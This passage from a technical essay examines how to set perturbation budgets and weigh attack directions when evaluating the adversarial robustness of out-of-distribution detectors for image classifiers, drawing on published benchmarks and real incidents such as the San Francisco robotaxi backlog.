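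Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved the matching result for classifiers. If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly under any change of up to ε. (At a gap of exactly 2ε, the halfway image is a tie, so the argument above uses a slightly larger gap.) Their classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. An attacker can alter images of every class, so a classifier always needs the double gap. A detector also needs it if both normal inputs and outliers can be attacked, but a smaller gap is enough if only one of them can.

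### Gaps in real datasets

Yang and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses a selection of ImageNet classes. They found each image's nearest neighbour with a different label, both within the training set and between the test and training sets. The last column shows half the smaller of these two gaps, which is the upper limit for a two-sided budget.

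| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training set | Half the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| House numbers | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Every usual budget is well below the ceiling. For CIFAR-10, the ceiling is about 27/255, more than three times the largest budget in the detection papers. However, the figures for house numbers and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. The gap is a minimum, so it is sensitive to mistakes in the data. The house-number data included one picture that appeared twice with different labels, which would make the gap zero, and one very noisy picture. Removing three images out of 73,257 raised the gap to 0.094.

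A worse problem is that a gap measured in a dataset can only overestimate the true one. A dataset of handwritten digits contains only a small sample of all the images that people would read as a 5, so the nearest 5 in the dataset is usually much further away than the nearest possible 5. The measured gap of 0.737 would suggest that a budget of 0.3 is safe, because twice 0.3 is only 0.6. Yet Tramèr and colleagues altered which digit people saw in more than a fifth of cases with changes of up to 0.3.

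The choice of distance also inflates the gap between classes, because the distance between two images depends only on the pixel value that differs most. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes some values along its edge from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the shifted image is almost as far from the original as two images can be, even though it shows the same digit. Large gaps between classes may therefore reflect sharp edges more than how different the classes are.

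For outlier detection, the relevant gap is between normal inputs and outliers, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. There seems to be no published figure for the gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers, or between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap between CIFAR-10 and 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of training outliers for both ALOE and GOOD, is known to be zero unless someone filters out the shared images, because CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images.

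The missing measurement needs only a nearest-neighbour search between two test sets. A few near-duplicates can make the minimum distance misleadingly small, so the share of outliers that have a normal input within 2ε would be more useful. A high share would mean that no detector could do well at that budget. A low share would be weaker evidence, for the reasons above.

Even a large true gap would not by itself make a detector robust. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images, and that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference. They conclude that current training methods, rather than the data, are the limit. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar view and stresses the amount of training data, since the difficulty is learning a robust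 classifier that generalises. Robustness at 8/255 requires a gap of more than 16/255, and the nearest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 54/255 apart. If the gap between CIFAR-10 and its usual outliers is at all similar, ALOE's failure at 8/255 is probably a failure of training too.

### Different budgets for the two sides

Papers that attack both sides usually give normal inputs and outliers the same budget, but the budgets can differ as long as their sum stays below the gap. In the last row of the patch example, normal patches can change by 3 and outliers by 8, and a detector can still get every patch right because 3 + 8 is less than 12. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* notes that the permitted changes could differ between the two sides, although its own objective uses L2 distance for both.

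A larger budget for outliers than for inliers often makes sense, because a mailbox can change much more than a stop sign before the right decision changes, and because many attackers control only the outliers. Near-outliers are the exception, because a small change may be enough to make a CIFAR-100 pickup truck look like a CIFAR-10 truck. The outlier budget for that pair of datasets may therefore have to be smaller than the budget for house numbers as outliers.

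Azizmalayeri and colleagues write in their appendix that they attacked both sides at once mainly to show how the scores shift, and that attacking one side at a time is more reasonable in practice. On that view, the figures to quote for ATD are 0.837 and 0.862 rather than 0.693. However, in the patch example, AUROC would be perfect if either the normal patches or the outliers alone were attacked by 8, but the two cases need different thresholds. Since a deployed detector has only one threshold, the evaluator should fix it before attacking each side.

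### What larger training budgets cost

A defender who expects larger changes can train against them, but ordinary detection may suffer. *One Model, Many Behaviors* has the clearest figures, from a series of ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, adversarially trained at different budgets. The table shows their accuracy and AUROC on unaltered images, with AUROC averaged over 21 detectors and eight outlier datasets.

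| Training budget | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 0.889 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.873 |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.859 |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.834 |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.803 |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.706 |

Raising the allowed change from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered AUROC more than going from no adversarial training to 4/255 did. The drop was small at 1/255, which fits with ALOE's good results on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at that size.

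Nobody had trained these networks for detection or on sample outliers, so the figures apply to adding a detector to an already trained robust classifier. Training the detector itself on attacked inputs can reduce its performance on unaltered inputs much less. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ATD's separate detection network on unaltered inputs, its AUROC was 0.947 without an attack and 0.511 with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked. Training it on inputs attacked at 8/255 changed these figures to 0.943 and 0.693. The detector gained 0.182 under attack and lost only 0.004 without one, although this comparison leaves out the performance the underlying classifier had already lost when it was made robust.

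The training budget can also be smaller than the largest change the detector should withstand. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained GOOD on house numbers with a budget of 0.03 and then tested it at 0.06. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers, its AUROC under attack fell only from 0.977 to 0.917, and its guaranteed AUROC from 0.973 to 0.806. The drop was much larger for ACET, trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. Its AUROC on attacked CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.745 at that budget to 0.345 at 0.03. House numbers are easy to tell apart from natural photographs, so GOOD probably had a wider margin between inliers and outliers.

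### Four ways to choose a budget

Researchers most often justify the limit by how visible the changes are, but this doesn't determine a specific number. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose 0.01 for CIFAR-10 because the changes are hardly visible, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues defended a budget three times as large on nearly the same grounds. The right limit presumably depends on the picture, since a faint pattern shows up more easily on a clear sky than on gravel. Visibility is also the wrong condition for most outliers, because an obvious change can leave them outliers, just as a repainted mailbox is still a mailbox.

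Following convention at least makes results comparable, because a reader who knows how classifiers perform at 8/255 can see whether a detector does better or worse. But the convention comes from work on normal images, and papers don't apply it consistently. Yang and colleagues list 0.1 as the usual budget for handwritten digits, but GOOD used 0.3.

The conventional limits may also shrink to what current defences can withstand. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the normal data, they tested at 4/255 instead of 8/255, noting that robust classifiers have an accuracy below 20% on it at 8/255. GOOD also uses smaller budgets for harder images, going from 0.3 to 0.03 to 0.01. This may be sensible engineering, but an attacker has no reason to make smaller changes when the dataset is harder.

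A measured gap between outliers and normal inputs can rule out a budget that is too large. If many outliers have normal inputs within 2ε, a two-sided test at ε includes some cases that no detector could get right. A large gap is not enough to justify a budget, as the digits example shows, so human labels are needed as well.

The attacker the system will actually face is the best guide to the budget, though also the least convenient. On a photo-sharing site that screens uploads, an attacker can change every pixel of their own pictures but can't change anyone else's. The budget for normal inputs is therefore zero, and the budget for outliers is limited only by what the picture must still show. For a printed road sign, a change of 1/255 is probably too small to matter, because camera noise would swamp it. Few applications will have an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8/255 but no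 pixel by more.

Because the right budget varies so much, reporting a detector's results at a single budget is a poor way to describe its performance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues plot AUROC against the budget for attacks on normal inputs, on outliers and on both, so readers can look up the budget that fits the attacker they have in mind. The curve for outliers should stop at the budget where people start to see road signs in the altered mailboxes, because beyond it the detector is right to accept some of the images counted as missed outliers.

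## Which direction is easier to attack and which costs more

An outlier attack has to raise the detector's score, and an inlier attack has to lower it. Raising the score is easier for many detectors, but the harm from the resulting errors can differ by much more than the difficulty of causing them.

When the score is the largest logit, raising it is probably easier than lowering it. Suppose the logits change linearly with the pixels within the budget. A perturbation that lowers the score by 2 must lower the winning class's logit by at least 2, so reversing every pixel change raises that logit, and therefore the score, by at least 2. But reversing a perturbation that raises the score by 2 may lower it by less than 2. For example, a perturbation might raise a stop sign's "stop" logit from 4 to 6 and lower "yield" from 1 to -1. Reversing it lowers "stop" to 2 but raises "yield" to 3, so the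 score falls only from 4 to 3. Real networks are only roughly linear, and the two attacks start from different images, so the asymmetry is likely but not proven.

### Informed and uninformed attackers

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025) compared the two directions on Tiny ImageNet in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. Their network was trained on 20 of the 200 classes, and images from the other 180 served as outliers. With the largest logit as the score, the AUROC was 0.83 without an attack.

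An informed attacker knows whether an image is normal or an outlier. An uninformed attacker doesn't know, so they push every score in the same direction. Most attackers are probably informed, since anyone who disguises a mailbox knows it is a mailbox. An uninformed attacker might plant software between a car's camera and its classifier to alter every image.

When informed attackers took many small steps, AUROC fell to 0.01 if they altered the outliers and 0.06 if they altered the normal images. With a single step, it fell to 0.12 for outliers and 0.34 for normal images. Altering the outliers did more damage in both cases, but with enough steps either attack reversed the ranking almost completely. The budget was 0.07 (about 18/255, more than twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10), except in the single-step attack on normal images, where it was 0.04. Part of the drop from 0.34 to 0.06 may therefore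 come from the larger budget.

For uninformed attackers, who took a single step, the order reversed, and lowering every score reduced AUROC more than raising every score did. Enevoldsen and colleagues' explanation is that raising scores lifts normal images along with outliers, which largely preserves their ranking, while lowering scores tends to push normal images down further than outliers, which mixes the two groups.

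Lowering every score brought AUROC down to about 0.5 at a budget of around 0.3. Changes of that size are plainly visible, and Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that very noisy images get roughly random scores, so the attack may have worked at that budget by ruining the images. Enevoldsen and colleagues also tested only one dataset and one network design.

### Why AUROC can hide a successful attack

Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, whereas a deployed system needs a threshold chosen in advance. Suppose three normal inputs score 6, 7 and 8, three outliers score 2, 3 and 4, and the detector accepts anything above 5.

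| Uninformed attack | Normal inputs | Outliers | AUROC | False alarms | Missed outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Raises every score by 4 | 10, 11, 12 | 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Lowers normal inputs by 4.5 and outliers by 1 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |

The attack that raises every score gets every outlier accepted but does not lower AUROC. FPR95 would not reveal the attack either if the evaluator reset the threshold to accept 95% of the attacked normal inputs.

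The distinction between informed and uninformed attackers therefore matters less in deployment than for AUROC. Both can alter an outlier in the same way, so at a fixed threshold they get the same share of outliers accepted. An uninformed attacker who raises every score also makes the detector accept more normal inputs, which reduces false alarms. This attacker therefore can't increase missed outliers and false alarms at the same time.

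Enevoldsen and colleagues report results that also suggest raising scores is easier than lowering them. Their attack raised the median outlier's score above the 99th percentile of the unaltered test images, so at least half of the altered outliers would pass almost any sensible threshold. The inlier attack could not push the median normal image's score below the 1st percentile, but that doesn't show how many normal images a fixed threshold would reject.

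The choice of threshold matters even without an attacker. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each outlier dataset, although a deployed detector has only one. They tested ODIN on CIFAR-10 at two fixed thresholds. One rejected 5% of normal images and missed 51% of house numbers. The other, chosen using CIFAR-100 images, rejected 20% of normal images but missed only 17% of house numbers. ODIN's AUROC on house numbers was 0.90 in both cases.

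### Detectors that resist one direction

Some detectors add their own perturbation to each input before scoring it, which can protect them more against one direction of attack than the other. Stoica and colleagues measured this with 40 steps of PGD. The table shows AUROC at a budget of 8/255, averaged over six outlier datasets. GEN scores an input by how spread out its class probabilities are. PRO-GEN and ROSS-GEN apply the PRO and ROSS methods to GEN.

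| Detector | CIFAR-10: normal images lowered | CIFAR-10: outliers raised | CIFAR-100: normal images lowered | CIFAR-100: outliers raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.185 | 0.057 |
| Energy | 0.208 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| GEN | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| PRO-GEN | 0.560 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| ROSS-GEN | 0.569 | 0.543 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of outliers did more damage to every detector in the table. On CIFAR-100, the energy score and GEN did slightly worse when the attack lowered the scores of normal images, but these AUROCs are so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. At 4/255, GEN's two figures on CIFAR-100 were 0.232 and 0.233. The CIFAR-10 pattern doesn't hold for every detector. The undefended vision transformer that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with a Mahalanobis score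 was much weaker against attacks on normal inputs.

PRO takes several small steps that lower an input's score, then classifies the input by the lowered score, because outliers' scores usually fall further. A plausible reason PRO defends better against inlier attacks is that an attacked normal image's score has little further to fall, while the scores of unaltered outliers still drop, which restores some of the gap. After an outlier attack, PRO would have to undo the whole increase, and its steps are too small for that. GEN alone was already weaker against raised outliers on CIFAR-10, however, and PRO added 0.30 to its AUROC against lowered normal images but only 0.07 against raised outliers.

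ODIN nudges scores upward, so it should help more against attacks that raise outliers' scores than against attacks that lower normal images' scores. Stoica and colleagues' text and table are inconsistent on this. For CIFAR-100 at 4/255, their text gives ODIN an AUROC of 0.314 against lowered normal images and 0.278 against raised outliers, but their table reverses these figures. The table is more likely to be right because it matches their explanation. By the table's figures, ODIN did better than plain softmax against raised outliers (0.314 versus 0.218) and worse against lowered normal images (0.278 versus 0.324).

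### Whether ROSS is really symmetric

Let *m* be the median score of the 25 noisy copies that ROSS makes of an input, and *d* the scores' typical distance from it. The final score is

$$s_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(\tau,m)+\max(0,\,m-\tau)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big)$$

where τ is the level that 95% of held-out normal images exceed and λ is 0.05. With τ = 5 and *m* = 6, an input whose scores vary by 0.5 gets 6.1, while one whose scores vary by 0.01 gets 11. The bonus for stability can change the ranking a great deal, and so AUROC. But a detector with its threshold at τ makes the same decisions with or without it, because the final score exceeds τ exactly when the median does. At that threshold, any protection comes from taking the median of noisy copies.

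The symmetry also depends on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, ROSS-GEN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.569 against normal images with lowered scores and 0.543 against outliers with raised scores, both only slightly better than chance. With a standard deviation of 0.025, these figures were 0.448 and 0.189, so most of the asymmetry returned. The larger noise reduced AUROC on unaltered images from 0.912 to 0.847.

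A bigger concern is that the attacks in the main results used the gradient of the base score, here GEN, without accounting for the noise or the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over random noise and targeted ROSS directly, but they report it only for CIFAR-10 at 4/255, with five noisy copies instead of 25. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving AUROC about 0.03 higher. They argue that gradients averaged over noise are unreliable and that the base score gives the attacker better directions. Even if so, an attacker who knows the whole detector can always use the simpler attack, so the weaker result mainly suggests that the adaptive attack needed more work. An obvious next step would be an attack that raises an outlier's median score and makes its noisy scores more stable at the same time.

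Gursoy and Mansard attacked their own detector, TriScore, by taking gradients through all three of its signals, using an approximation where the exact derivative was awkward. They first checked that the version they attacked reproduced the deployed scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows why such tests matter for scores based on stability. Its consistency score separated unaltered images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence, but the attack did not target the consistency score. The paper does not claim adversarial robustness.

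### Putting a price on each error

The easier attack isn't necessarily the one that costs more. Let *n* be the number of inputs that attackers alter in one direction, *a* the share of them on which the attack succeeds, and *b* the share that the detector would have got wrong anyway. If each error costs *c*, the attack adds

$$\text{extra cost}=n\,(a-b)\,c$$

Suppose a fleet of cars encounters 100,000 road signs and 1,000 outliers a day. The detector normally rejects 5% of the signs and misses 20% of the outliers. Attackers alter 1,000 signs and 100 outliers, and the detector then rejects 90% of the altered signs and misses 90% of the altered outliers. The attacks add 850 false alarms and 70 missed outliers.

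If a false alarm costs $1, because a remote operator glances at the picture and confirms the sign, the attack on signs adds $850. If a missed outlier costs $50, because the car brakes hard for no reason, the attack on outliers adds $3,500 and is clearly the bigger problem. But if there is no operator and the car sometimes drives past a stop sign it has rejected, a false alarm might cost $20 on average, and the attack on signs then adds $17,000. The two attacks add the same cost when a missed outlier costs about 12 times as much as a false alarm.

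These numbers are invented, but they show that ease of attack may matter little. If each attack succeeds at least half the time, its exact success rate changes the totals by less than a factor of three. Costs and the number of inputs the attacker can reach can vary by factors of hundreds. If attackers can't alter normal inputs at all, as in most network intrusion, *n* is zero for the inlier attack and the one-sided threat model is right.

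### When the operators cannot keep up

Treating every false alarm as equally harmful assumes that somebody is free to answer each one. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco while Waymo's driverless taxis were in service. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a human for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and Waymo temporarily paused its service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, because the company could not help so many cars at once.

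The same effect would change the example above. On an ordinary day, the fleet's detector rejects 5,000 signs and 800 outliers. Suppose operators can answer 6,300 requests a day and each request beyond that strands a car, which costs a further $30. The attack on signs raises the total to 6,650 requests, so 350 go unanswered. The attack therefore adds $11,350 in costs instead of $850, although each answered request still costs $1. An attacker who knew the operators were already busy could do the same damage with fewer altered signs.

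Nobody attacked the cars during the power cut, but people have deliberately stopped driverless taxis. In July 2023, anti-car activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the taxis' hoods. KQED, a local public broadcaster, describes a car that switched on its flashing orange lights and stayed put. The activists published instructions and, according to Fortune (2023), told people to make sure the car was empty. These reports show that people will trigger a safety response on purpose when it is cheap and easy, which weakens the argument that attackers gain little from a rejection. However, the cones weren't small perturbations, and the reports don't show that an outlier detector stopped the cars.

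These cases can't show which direction of attack is more common in practice, because successful outlier attacks may be harder to notice. People on the street can see a stranded car, but a system that accepts an altered outlier keeps running as usual.

Other systems that hand difficult cases to people have the same weakness. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* gives the example of a hospital that must do unnecessary further analysis because an attack made its model uncertain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes earlier work in which attackers poison the training data so that many later inputs trigger the fallback, which can increase reliance on costly human intervention.

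False alarms may also make missed outliers more likely. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) notes that operators may disregard a system whose predictions all look unreliable. If they respond to many false alarms by lowering the detector's threshold or switching it off, the attacker's outliers need little or no disguise.

### Flooding reviewers with altered outliers

An outlier attack can also overload people directly, which was the aim of Sehwag and colleagues' attack on Clarifai's content-moderation service. This was an outlier attack because the service accepted altered outlier images as members of a known class, but the intended harm was the kind that would be expected from false alarms.

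The service classifies images as safe, suggestive, explicit, gore or drugs. The attack got each of the 30 harmless images classified into each of the four objectionable categories, with an average confidence of 0.7. In one example, a change of up to 16/255 took an image from 96% "safe" to 90% "explicit". Sehwag and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use many fake accounts to upload such images in bulk, but they didn't test this. Their attack averaged about 3,000 queries per image, so 10,000 separate images would take about 30 million queries, which a service might well notice. An attacker could presumably use fewer queries by slightly varying images that had already worked.

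Adding an outlier detector would not necessarily help. If the detector rejects the altered pictures and sends them to the same moderators, the attacker gets the same result. The attacker might not need to alter pictures at all, since the detector should easily reject ordinary noise images. The system would need a way to reduce the moderators' workload, such as limiting how many rejected pictures each account can send for review.

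Reviewers can face many false alarms even without an attacker. Sehwag and colleagues cite reports that software London's Metropolitan Police used to find nudity in photographs wrongly flagged many desert scenes, which people often use as screen wallpaper.

The direction of an attack therefore doesn't determine the type of harm. An altered outlier can make a car brake or waste a moderator's time, and an altered stop sign can make a car hand control to an operator or drive through a junction without stopping. An evaluator has to find out what the system does after each decision before estimating the harm.

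### Charging more for rejecting small changes

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues want rejecting a barely changed input to cost the most because a classifier can usually label such an input correctly. A heavily changed input may be impossible to label correctly, and rejecting it may then be the best option. One of their penalties for rejecting an input altered by *r* is

$$\ell(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

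where *t* controls how quickly the penalty falls. With a budget of 8/255 and *t* = 2, rejecting an unaltered image costs 1, rejecting one altered by 2/255 costs 0.56, and rejecting one altered by 6/255 costs 0.06. An accepted wrong label always costs 1. A simpler penalty charges the full cost for rejecting changes up to a chosen size and nothing for larger ones.

The table shows the average loss when the attacker chooses the outcome with the highest loss for each image. The perturbation budgets are 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. CCAT is the method from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. CPR rejects an input if a short PGD search finds a nearby input that gets a different label.

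| Defence | Digits: altered inputs rejected free | Digits: gradual penalty, *t* = 2 | CIFAR-10: altered inputs rejected free | CIFAR-10: full penalty up to 0.4/255 | CIFAR-10: gradual penalty, *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.945 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.042 | 0.130 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

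CCAT's loss on CIFAR-10 reached its maximum as soon as rejecting tiny changes was penalised. A change of 0.4/255 is less than half a brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it. The result shows that the classifier is very fragile, but an attacker could exploit a change that small only by feeding exact pixel values straight into the network. The two TRADES defences were hardly affected on CIFAR-10, so a system can reject some inputs without giving attackers as easy a way to force rejections.

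On digits, the best defence depended on the penalty for rejecting altered inputs. CPR had the lowest loss when there was no penalty. Under the gradual penalty, the simple confidence threshold did better, because CPR tends to reject heavily altered digits that the classifier could still have labelled correctly.

A penalty for rejection that falls as the change to the input grows is a sensible way to judge a classifier, because heavily altered inputs are harder to classify, but it is a poorer measure of harm. A passenger is in as much danger when the car ignores a heavily altered stop sign as when it ignores a barely altered one, provided that other drivers can still read the sign and expect the car to stop. An estimate of an attack's harm should therefore base the penalty on what the car does after a rejection, regardless of the size of the change.
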